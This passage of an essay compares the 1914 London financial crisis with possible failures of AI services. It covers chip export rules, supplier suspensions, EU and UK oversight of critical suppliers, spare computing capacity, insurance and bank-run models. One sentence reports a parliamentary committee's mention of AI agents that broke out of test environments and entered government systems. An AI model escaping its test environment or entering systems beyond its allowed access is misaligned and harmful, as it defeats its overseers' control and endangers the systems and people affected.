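Germany had been preparing a substitute for British cables for more than a decade. Britain censored news from South Africa during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which convinced many German officials that they could not rely on its cables. The German Colonial Office then invested heavily in wireless stations, as Tworek describes in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019). But the wireless network also depended on other countries, and the US Navy closed German stations on American soil while the United States was still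 neutral.

The war also cut connections that no one had targeted. Japan was Britain's ally, but it lost its route to London through Siberia. This is why Brown found that Japan had no usable export bills in London in August.

### Whether Britain had planned to do more

The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that Britain had planned to use its economic position to win the war quickly (discussed in Epstein, Brobst and colleagues, *Roundtable XV-18*, 2014). He says that between 1905 and 1912, officers at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, worked out how to paralyse the German economy by denying it British shipping, credit, insurance and communications. Britain had the largest merchant fleet, and most ocean cables touched British territory (War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*).

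A traditional blockade required officials to work out who owned each cargo and where it was going. This had become very difficult, because shippers could use the telegraph to change a cargo's buyer and destination during the voyage. Refusing Germany the services that all trade needed would avoid the problem. The financial panic of 1907 had also persuaded many observers that a shock could spread quickly. An Admiralty memorandum of 1908 predicted that Germany would suffer unemployment, distress and eventually bankruptcy.

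Lambert's main evidence that politicians adopted the plan is a meeting of the Committee of Imperial Defence in December 1912. Nine senior ministers attended, including the Prime Minister, and the government later authorised the Admiralty to begin some of the measures as soon as war broke out.

The British government started to retreat within weeks of the outbreak of war. American cotton growers had borrowed against their crop and had to sell it to repay their loans, but they could not find ships to carry it to Europe. President Wilson, whose party depended on southern voters, faced elections in three months. He tried to put German ships sheltering in American ports under the American flag. In Britain, bankers and shipowners who stood to profit from the trade also objected. In October the government let goods through to neutral ports, and many of these goods went on to Germany. Trade between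 the United States and Scandinavia rose sharply that winter, and Lambert argues that London banks financed the traffic and British ships carried it.

Lambert mostly blames the failure on quarrels between government departments. Harold James, one of the reviewers, draws on Lambert's own evidence to argue that the policy failed because it hurt neutral countries first and the United States most. James's explanation is more convincing because the unplanned stoppage in July had also hurt American debtors, before Britain was at war. It is hard to disrupt a financial centre that everyone uses in a way that hurts only one country.

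Other historians deny that there was a plan to win the war this way. Seligmann's *Failing to Prepare for the Great War* argues that the Admiralty wanted to attack German trade to provoke the German fleet into a battle it would lose. He quotes war plans and senior officers giving this reason between 1908 and 1913. In the plan of December 1912, the month of Lambert's crucial meeting, the Admiralty expected that Germany would be tempted to send out its ships to rescue its trade.

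Seligmann also notes that in May 1912 the Admiralty gave up its plan to keep ships close to the German coast. Under international law, only a close blockade would have allowed Britain to stop all seaborne trade with German ports. Without one, Britain had only the weaker right to seize war materials. He reasons that if the Admiralty had been relying on economic collapse for victory, giving up its best means of causing one would have produced consternation, but it did not. In another article, *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, he criticises revisionist historians for explaining away missing evidence by saying that the navy destroyed it.

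Lambert's evidence shows that ministers took economic pressure seriously enough to authorise it in advance, but Seligmann has better evidence of what naval planners expected from it. Lambert and Seligmann disagree much less about the obstacles. Years before the war Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, warned that "a powerful neutral would make its protests felt so forcibly" that Britain would have to stop seizing neutral ships. Treasury and Board of Trade officials warned a government inquiry in 1912 that ending trade with Germany, Britain's best customer, might harm British finances as much as German industry.

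According to Seligmann, Britain did not try to stop all German trade until March 1915. It had no single ministry for the task until 1916, and it had to consider neutral opinion until the United States joined the war in 1917. London's bankers and dealers had accidentally stopped most of the world's foreign exchange business in about four days, but the government took more than two years to exclude one country thoroughly.

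### Power over a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a general theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that many networks come to depend on a few hubs because newcomers connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about its users (the "panopticon effect") and stop opponents from using it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs laws and agencies that can make private firms cooperate.

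Britain used its position both to cut Germany off from London's services and to gather information. The insurers at Lloyd's of London helped naval intelligence track ships and cargoes.

The 1906 ledgers showed that no London firm was indispensable, and this theory explains why that gave foreigners so little protection from the British government. A merchant could replace one London guarantor with another, but both had to obey the proclamation. In the earlier formula for several suppliers failing together, a government order is a common shock to every supplier it covers. A business with accounts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is fairly well protected if one of them fails, but not if the US government orders all three to stop serving it. It could then still run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers.

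### Chips that Chinese companies use from abroad

The United States has used its position most directly by controlling exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies could get around these controls by renting chips in other countries, since the chips never entered China. BIS, the export control agency of the US Department of Commerce, announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026).

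Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, where

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

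Nvidia's H100 chip performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the chips in a large AI data centre.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions themselves. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies operating there.

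The American rule is based on ownership, so it treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese, whereas British law in 1914 let a German bank's branch in Buenos Aires keep dealing with London. BIS had already confirmed on 31 May that its older licence requirement for chip exports covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

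Both systems share the weakness of depending on what the intermediary knows. In 1914 a London bank could pay a bill unless it had reasonable grounds to believe that an enemy held the bill. A chip supplier today needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

The threshold may leave another gap because it applies to one data centre, or to several that work together over a network. A company might stay under it by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. These could be enough to answer customers' requests but would be much less useful for training a large model, because the chips would have to work together and the sites would then count as one.

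American policy has changed direction several times, partly for the same reason as British policy in 1914. In January 2025 the government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies and friendly governments protested, and in May BIS said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get permission to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The restrictions on remote use followed ten months later. BIS is taking comments on them until 19 January 2027, so they may also change.

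### Suspensions by companies and orders to stop using them

Companies can also withdraw access, sometimes much faster. On 18 July 2025, the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their email and Teams. Nayara said it had received no notice. It moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company, and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. The case involved office software rather than AI, but it shows that a company can lose a service because of sanctions that its own country has not adopted.

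Model providers have usually cut off access by country. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, which it had never officially supported, that it would block their access from 9 July. Within days, Chinese AI companies offered to help them switch. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese business customers through data centres outside China, so some customers could still use the models despite the ban. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and excluded companies that were more than half owned by firms in China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operated.

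A government can also order its own agencies to drop a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence department had up to six months to replace them, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI at about the same time. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March.

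### Who could find a substitute

| Who lost access | Warning | Substitute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German debtors, 1914 | None | Neutral markets, especially Switzerland | Some payments continued, with difficulty |
| German telegraph users, 1914 | Less than a day | Wireless | More than ten years of preparation |
| Chinese users of OpenAI's API, 2024 | About two weeks | Chinese models, or OpenAI's through Microsoft | Days |
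| Nayara Energy, 2025 | None | An Indian email service | Days |
| US defence department, 2026 | Up to six months | Other American models | Months, if the order had stood |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad, 2026 | 90 days for existing services | Licences or Chinese chips | Not yet known |

The length of the warning mattered less than whether a supplier outside the excluding government's reach already sold a substitute. Nayara had no warning but could buy email from an Indian company the same week. Chinese developers could switch models quickly because Chinese companies had already built their own. Advanced chips are harder to replace, since a new supplier has to design them and find a factory that can make them. But Chinese companies have had longer than the 90 days to prepare, because the American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022.

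## Which remedies of 1914 have an equivalent for AI services

Some of the 1914 remedies only changed what people were allowed or required to do, and a government could copy them within a day if several AI services stopped. Others supplied something the market lacked, such as banknotes or a safe place to deliver gold. For AI, somebody has to build the equivalents before the failure.

| Measure in 1914 | Nearest equivalent for AI | Position in December 2026 |
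|---|---|---|
| Closing the stock exchanges | Halting automated activity | Each company can halt its own agents |
| Moratorium | Suspended deadlines and contract penalties | Governments could legislate quickly |
| New York's list of foreign debts | Registers of technical dependencies | EU financial firms must keep them |
| Bank of England lending | Reserved computing capacity | Private contracts |
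| Gold depository in Ottawa | A second site | Common, but sites often share software |
| Emergency currency | Local or open-weight models | Available to firms with suitable chips |
| Treasury guarantee | Public backing for insurers | Proposals |

### Halting agents and extending deadlines

In 1914 the New York Stock Exchange closed after a vote by 36 men in one room. AI agents have no common trading floor, so a government that wanted to halt them would have to work through companies they share, such as model providers or payment firms, and would also need a trigger for the halt. American share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. Nobody publishes a comparable index that would show when purchasing agents are all placing the same mistaken order.

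Britain may also lack the legal authority. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in AI regulation. Its summary mentions agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, so the MPs probably had dangerous systems in mind. The same power could also help when ordinary agents flood a damaged service with repeated requests.

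A halt also does damage. If an agent is stopped after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, a clerk has to work out what happened. Letting agents finish their current tasks while refusing new ones would avoid most of this damage, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that was doing harm. If only one provider halts, its customers may move to the others, as sellers moved to London in July 1914.

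Extending deadlines is easier. Many contracts already excuse a delay caused by events outside a company's control, though a court might decide that a company relying on AI should have had a second supplier. Governments can also move their own deadlines. On 17 April 2018, the last day for filing American tax returns, the tax authority's computers failed, and it gave taxpayers one more day.

Extending a deadline passes the delay to someone else, as the moratorium on bills did to the discount houses. If a wholesaler gets three more days to deliver, its customers have empty shelves for three days. The British Act of 31 August 1914 is probably the best model, because it gave relief only to debtors who could show that the war had stopped them paying. A modern version could require a company to show that its AI service had failed and that it had no other way to do the work. The company could prove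 the failure from the provider's records, but it would be much harder to prove that it had no alternative.

### What the law requires

The organisers of New York's gold fund learned who owed what only after the crisis had begun. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to maintain registers of their contracts with technology suppliers at all times. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three EU financial authorities used these registers to choose 19 suppliers to oversee directly, which they named on 18 November 2025. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA* (2025), lists cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of financial software among them.

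Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria, which include how easily customers could find an alternative. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, perhaps because oversight would reassure banks. He gave no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) says only that the law could "eventually" reach them.

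The overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a supplier obstructs them, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months, a maximum of about half of 1 per cent of a year's turnover. It is less clear whether they could control an American company in practice. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about this, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

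Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designated four companies, belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although the big cloud companies also sell access to AI models.

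These suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. They must also submit an annual self-assessment, according to the law firm Linklaters in *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The FCA's *Critical third parties* explains that regulators oversee only the services the financial system depends on, and that financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

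A British bank must identify its most important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. If it sets a four-hour limit for payments, an outage like Amazon's in October 2025, which lasted more than 14 hours, would exceed it unless the bank could process payments another way. Shelby wants such limits to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones.

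AI developers are becoming hard to leave out of any remedy. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that a Bank of England and FCA survey found outside suppliers' AI in 53 per cent of "high-materiality" systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm. On 31 July 2026 the EU authorities issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced models. The law firm Goodwin, in *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), expects financial firms to question AI suppliers more closely about their subcontractors.

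Such questions may not produce a complete register. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-funded study, gives three reasons why a business may not know about a risk further up its supply chain. A supplier may keep the risk confidential or not know about it, or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' products work together. Technical dependencies also change faster than trade debts did. A bill drawn in July had a fixed amount and due date, but a model provider can move a customer's requests to another data centre without telling anyone.

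Better oversight of suppliers would leave many technology failures untouched, since outside suppliers caused only a third of those in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Oversight also costs money, and British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*). Both regimes protect only the financial sector, so a wholesaler or a hospital benefits at most indirectly.

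### Why a state can create money but not computing capacity

The Bank of England tripled its lending in six days at the end of July 1914. A cloud company that wanted to triple its computing capacity would need more buildings, chips, cooling and electricity. One of the fastest large projects so far is the Colossus data centre in Memphis, where xAI says it installed its first 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. The company used an existing factory building, and says others had told it to expect 24 months. Even the longest AI outages so far have ended within hours, too soon for new construction to help.

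Another advantage of money is that the promise of it can be enough, as it largely was with Britain's new banknotes. But an announcement cannot place orders for a wholesaler whose AI agent has stopped. At best, it might persuade companies to give up computing capacity they had booked only because they feared a shortage.

Computing capacity is also less interchangeable than money. If Anthropic's service fails, OpenAI cannot use its spare chips to run Claude, because it does not have the model. It can only offer Anthropic's customers a different model, which they may never have tested.

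Even in 1914, a state could create only its own money. A New York merchant could not pay a London debt with emergency notes and had to wait for shipments of gold or crops. A company that has lost its AI supplier is in much the same position, since it needs real capacity that already exists somewhere.

The spare capacity would have to be very large. If a provider with a share L of all the work fails, and a fraction f of that work is essential, the other providers need

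spare capacity = f × L ÷ (1 − L)

as a fraction of their usual load.

| Failed provider's share | Spare capacity needed for all its work | Spare capacity needed if a fifth is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 37% | 7% |
| 30% | 43% | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |

Cloud companies seldom publish how much of their AI capacity is idle, so outsiders cannot tell which of these amounts they could supply. Covering all of a failed provider's work would be extremely expensive, since the others would have to double their capacity to replace one with half the market, but covering only the essential work looks feasible.

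Providers could free even more capacity by stopping their own less urgent work. If a provider with half the market fails and the others have no spare capacity, they can still handle every essential request by serving those first, as long as no more than half of all requests are essential. A government could order this kind of rationing in a day, which is too little time to make more chips. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows the president to put defence orders ahead of others.

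Someone would then have to decide which requests are essential, and every customer would have a reason to say its own were. The Bank of England's committee faced a similar problem when it judged which acceptance houses' bills to buy, and it favoured firms it knew. Electricity companies avoid some of these arguments by charging factories less if they agree in advance to be cut off during a shortage. Amazon similarly rents out spare machines cheaply but can reclaim them with two minutes' notice.

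A company can also reserve machines for itself. The cost for each hour of outage covered is

hourly price of the reserve ÷ share of the time the main service is down

Suppose a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour. Claude's website was down about 0.6 per cent of the time in the summer of 2026, so a reserve server used only during outages would cost $24 ÷ 0.006, or $4,000, for every hour it was needed. A bank might pay this to keep payments moving, but a wholesaler that could place its orders the next morning probably would not. Running interruptible jobs on the server between outages would reduce the cost.

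Sharing a reserve among many companies is cheaper still, but it works only if they need it at different times. If a server can handle ten companies' essential work and a hundred have bought the right to use it, an outage at their common provider leaves ninety without a backup.

### Second sites

The depository in Ottawa worked because it avoided the sea crossing, the part of the route that had failed. A second data centre likewise helps only if it avoids whatever stopped the first. The Google and Cloudflare outages of 2025 spread through software that every site shared, so another site running that software would not have helped.

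A closer equivalent is a second route to the same model. For example, a customer can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud, and a fault in Anthropic's login system may not affect the Amazon route. The customer can keep using the model it has tested, but a fault in the model itself would affect both routes.

Form3, the payments company that the Treasury designated in November, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight. This tests the substitutes every day, because each cloud already carries real work. It also requires enough spare capacity for the remaining clouds to take over if one fails. If the clouds are of equal size, each can run at no more than 50 per cent of its capacity with two clouds, 67 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four.

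### Local and open-weight models

Emergency currency gave American banks a substitute they could obtain locally, on the strength of their own assets. A company with an open-weight model on its own computers has similar independence. But it must already have the chips, and the memory needed to hold the model is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where the parameters are the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is more than one Nvidia H100 can hold with its 80 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy, reduces this to 35 gigabytes and leaves room on one chip for the conversations themselves. A model with a trillion parameters needs 13 such chips even at 8 bits. A wholesaler might afford the smaller model, and that could be good enough for routine orders.

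Any American shop would take an emergency note, but a substitute model may respond incorrectly to instructions that developers wrote for another model, or return answers in a format that the ordering system rejects. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, which makes it a dependable fallback but also worries regulators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards for such irreversible releases.

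The fallback need not be an AI model. Shelby divides AI systems into those that another model could replace, those that a company could replace for a while with staff or simple rules, and those with no workable substitute. A bank's AI system for finding suspicious payments belongs in the second group if the bank has kept its old rule-based software, and in the third if it has scrapped that software. A call centre can take over from a customer-service model only if the bank has not cut the centre's staff.

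A fallback that exists on paper but has no trained people or working equipment is "fictional", in Shelby's word. Such a fallback is arguably worse than none if it persuades managers that they can depend on AI more heavily. The effect of a doubtful switch is easy to underestimate. If two independent suppliers are each down a fraction p of the time, and the switch between them works with probability q, then

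time without service = p × (1 − q × (1 − p))

| Chance that the switch works | Time without service if each supplier is down 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 0% | 1% |

A company whose switch works nine times out of ten is without service for about eleven times as long as one whose switch always works. A company can find out which row of the table it is in only by rehearsing the switch, and rehearsals are unpopular because each one could cause the interruption it is meant to prevent.

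### Insurance and many claims at once

In 1914 insurance helped to keep payments moving, whereas AI insurance mostly compensates businesses after a failure. A payout can keep a wholesaler solvent after a week of disruption, but it cannot get the missing orders placed.

Insurers already cover a good deal of AI risk without having priced it. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, say most of this risk falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues recommend covering AI explicitly, but advise insurers for now to exclude losses from the failure of a model provider, which is the event that would resemble 1914.

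The reason is that such a failure would produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies that each pay £100,000, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them, or £10 million, and will hardly ever pay more than £13 million. But the three main model providers serve an average of about 27 per cent of deployments each. If a provider of that size fails badly enough to trigger every policy that depends on it, the insurer owes about £267 million. Selling more policies would not help unless the new customers depended on other providers.

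Insurers normally use past claims to price a risk. That is difficult for AI agents because last year's claims come from much less capable ones. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They propose that insurers share incident records, model possible catastrophes and test customers' systems before setting a price. They think this would make explicit cover worth billions of dollars achievable by 2030.

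For the largest losses, they suggest that AI developers might insure one another through a jointly owned company, that insurers might sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and that governments might back the market. They compare the danger to the collapse of terrorism insurance after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. In their worst case, a disaster that did about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. As with gold in 1914, the loss of insurance could then stop activity that was otherwise still possible.

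The United States government shares terrorism losses with insurers, and now pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. Britain's Treasury guarantee of 1914 similarly let the Bank of England buy bills that nobody else would buy.

Public backing can be arranged much more quickly than computing capacity, but it can encourage the dependence that made it necessary. Suppose a fallback costs a company £20,000 a year and reduces its expected losses from outages by £50,000. Without insurance, the fallback is worth buying. If a publicly backed policy covers 80 per cent of those losses and costs the same with or without a fallback, the fallback saves the company only £10,000 in losses, and the company will probably cancel it. If thousands of companies do the same, the next outage will cost the government much more.

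The rescuers of 1914 limited this problem by charging acceptance houses extra interest and, in the later scheme for exporters, by leaving part of any loss with the local bank. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base their prices on each customer's safeguards, which would restore some of the incentive to keep a fallback. An insurer could offer a lower price only to companies that had successfully switched suppliers in the past six months.

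## Where the comparison with software fails

The remedies of 1914 are useful models only if a failure of AI services would resemble the crisis that produced them, and it might differ in several ways. Debts caused much of the trouble in 1914, fear stopped firms that were in working order, nobody could restore trust from a backup as they might with software, and the war lasted four years.

### Unpaid debts

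Bills of exchange kept falling due after the London market stopped. Two weeks into the stoppage, bills worth some £54 million had come due, and more followed every week because each bill ran for about three months.

A failed request to an AI model usually leaves no debt. Someone who wanted a letter translated can ask again later or do without. Queued requests can overload a service when it restarts, but the operator can delete them.

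Agents that buy, sell and make promises weaken this argument. Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 200 orders a day from shops and promises delivery in five days. It then has 1,000 orders outstanding at any time, and 400 of them fall due during a two-day outage, when the agent can't fill them. Some of the shops will have promised the same goods to their own customers.

Even so, the wholesaler is better off than a New York merchant in 1914, who knew what he owed but could not buy the sterling to pay it. The wholesaler still has its stock, vans and bank account. It only has to find out what the agent promised, which a clerk could do from a plain list of orders if the company keeps that list somewhere that does not depend on the AI service.

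The obligations also differ in size relative to capital. An acceptance house might guarantee three or four times its own capital, whereas most wholesalers could survive late deliveries worth a tenth of their capital. An AI failure would leave debts like those of 1914 only if agents made promises that were large compared with their companies' capital, fell due weeks later, and depended on other agents keeping theirs. Agents that lend, insure or guarantee payments would come closest to meeting these conditions.

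### Fear and hoarding

The acceptance houses and banks of 1914 could all have carried on dealing, but they chose to stop out of fear. Such fear can be self-fulfilling, because a firm that expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first. Fear plays no part in a server crash, and the server works again once engineers repair it.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave economists the standard model of this problem. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with 100 people who deposit $1 each. The bank lends out the $100. If it waits, the loans will be worth $200, but if it ends them early, it gets back only $100. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones.

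The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. People who made the loans themselves would get $1 or $2, and a cautious person prefers the smaller gap. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank pays them $32. The remaining $68 of loans grows to $136, which gives each of the other 75 depositors $1.81. More generally, if w people withdraw early,

payment to each person who waits = 2 × (100 − 1.28 × w) ÷ (100 − w)

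| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 | Nothing |

If 57 or more people withdraw, waiting pays less than the $1.28 available immediately. A depositor who expects only the 25 to withdraw should therefore wait, and one who expects 57 or more should withdraw immediately. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases.

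Diamond points out that a run starts only after a large change in beliefs, so the trigger has to be something that nearly everyone sees and knows that others have seen. A false newspaper story could start a run, because even readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw their money if they expect other readers to believe it.

However, Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* argues that real runs usually begin with bad news about a bank's assets. American runs between 1863 and 1913 typically came at the peak of the business cycle, when lenders could see that more borrowers might soon default. The 1914 crisis also began with bad news, and fear then spread the damage to sound debtors in New York and Brazil.

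Companies could hoard computing capacity in much the same way. Suppose 100 companies share 40 machines at a cloud company, and a quarter of them need one at any given time. Normally 25 machines are busy and 15 are free. Then some companies get nervous and reserve a machine permanently, whether they are using it or not. With h reservations,

machines left for the others = 40 − h

machines the others need = (100 − h) ÷ 4

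At 20 reservations, the others need 20 machines on average and have 20, so everyone can still get one. At 30 reservations, they need 17.5 on average and have only 10, so about 43 per cent of their needs go unmet. At 40 reservations, they get none.

If a reservation adds $15 an hour to a company's costs, it is a waste of money as long as few others have one. But with 30 reservations, a company without a reservation has a 25 per cent chance of needing a machine and a 43 per cent chance of then not finding one, or about an 11 per cent chance overall of going without. At that point, a reservation is worth buying for any company that would lose more than $140 from an hour without service. Each new reservation makes the shortage worse for the rest, even though no machine has broken.

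A run on machines should still do less damage than a run on a bank. The bank in Diamond's example destroys half the eventual value of every loan it ends early, while a machine left idle works just as well the next day. Customers who hoard machines also pay for them every hour, and a cloud company can raise its prices until they give some back.

It could also limit reservations to 20 in this example, which would leave enough machines for everyone else. Diamond's bank can stop a run in the same way by announcing that it will pay only 25 people early. Those who wait are then sure to get their $1.81, so they have no reason to hurry. He adds that this works badly when nobody knows how many depositors really need their money. Similarly, nobody would know how many companies really needed a machine after a large AI outage.

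Nobody seems to have documented a run on AI computing capacity. One would become more likely if cloud companies sold many more cheap rights to emergency machines than they had machines, just as banks owe depositors more cash than they hold. Purchasing agents that read the same news could then all claim their machines within seconds.

### Restoring from a copy

Engineers can often repair software within hours by going back to a version that worked. That kind of repair would not have helped in 1914. Kleinworts still had its staff, ledgers and reports on clients, but it was missing payments from abroad, which no copy of its records could have produced.

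A copy of a model is useful only if there are chips to run it on. If a fire or an electrical fault destroyed a large data centre, the owner would have to find other machines or wait for new ones. xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 chips, which was unusually fast. Restoring the model also would not replace a clerk who knew how to place orders by hand but left two years ago.

A backup may also contain the fault. Suppose a wholesaler discovers that its AI agent has been recording some orders wrongly for three weeks. Restoring yesterday's records brings back almost all the mistakes, while restoring records from before the fault loses three weeks of orders. At 200 orders a day, there are 4,200 to check, which would take a clerk checking 20 an hour 210 hours, or more than five working weeks. If the fault arose in the model's training, every copy of the model has it, and customers may have to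 use a different model until the developer trains a corrected one.

Agents that keep their own records and memories already make software harder to restore, because a backup lacks anything they recorded after it was made. The difference from 1914 will shrink further if companies let these records pile up unchecked and stop employing people who can do the work without AI.

Trust also returned faster in 1914 than the contrast with software suggests. London's acceptance houses were guaranteeing new bills again after about seven weeks, while many of their foreign clients still could not pay. Buyers trusted the new guarantees because the Bank of England had agreed to wait for repayment. Governments can sometimes make this kind of repair, which is not available to engineers.

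### A cause that lasted four years

Engineers can usually remove the cause of an outage, for example by withdrawing an update or rerouting traffic. In 1914, nobody in the City of London could end the war, which probably did most of the lasting damage.

The stoppage depended less on how long the war lasted, since nearly every market reopened while the fighting continued. If diplomats had settled the crisis on 1 August, dealers would still have had a frightening week, but most foreign clients could probably have paid within a few months.

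Some causes of an AI failure could also last for years. A government can exclude a country's companies for as long as it likes. A war over Taiwan could close the factories that make most of the advanced chips, and other manufacturers would need years to replace them. Existing chips would keep working, though, so the shortage would grow gradually as machines wore out and demand increased. A lasting cause would stop AI services suddenly only if they depended on a constant supply of something that a distant event could cut off. Electricity is the obvious example, but large data centres normally have emergency generators that can run until their fuel is used up.

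### Better precedents for particular failures

Three more recent events resemble particular AI failures more closely than 1914 does:

| Event | How fast it spread | How long recovery took | AI failure it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | About 7 minutes, after an hour of local failures | Up to 4 days in the United States, over a week in parts of Ontario | One provider's failure overloads others |
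| Flash crash, May 2010 | Minutes | Less than an hour | Agents stop dealing with one another |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 10 days for nearly all machines | A faulty update reaches everyone |

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy had failed to keep trees away from its lines. Starting at 3:05 p.m., three major lines failed after touching trees. FirstEnergy's alarm system was not working, so its operators did not realise how bad the situation was.

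Just before the first line failed, the network could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. The London money market of 1906 passes a similar test. Neither result is strong evidence that the system could withstand several failures with a common cause. That cause was overgrown trees in Ohio and the threat of war in London.

Each lost line pushed more power onto the others. Shortly before 4:06 p.m. another important line became so overloaded that its protective relay, an automatic switch meant to disconnect a damaged line, disconnected it as if it were damaged. Relays disconnected thirteen more important lines in the same way over the next five minutes. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. Every relay had worked as its owners intended, protecting one line and passing the load to the next, much as banks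 had done when they called in their loans in July 1914.

The Task Force thought that without these relays, some of the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes. Operators might then have noticed the problem and cut off some customers to save the rest. Most of New England kept its power because it had separated from the failing network with enough generation of its own.

Software that automatically moves customers to another AI provider works rather like one of these relays, because it protects one customer but adds to the load on other providers. But when a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines within seconds and without anyone's permission, whereas an AI provider can turn new customers away. An AI cascade should therefore be easier to stop, at least for the existing customers of the surviving providers.

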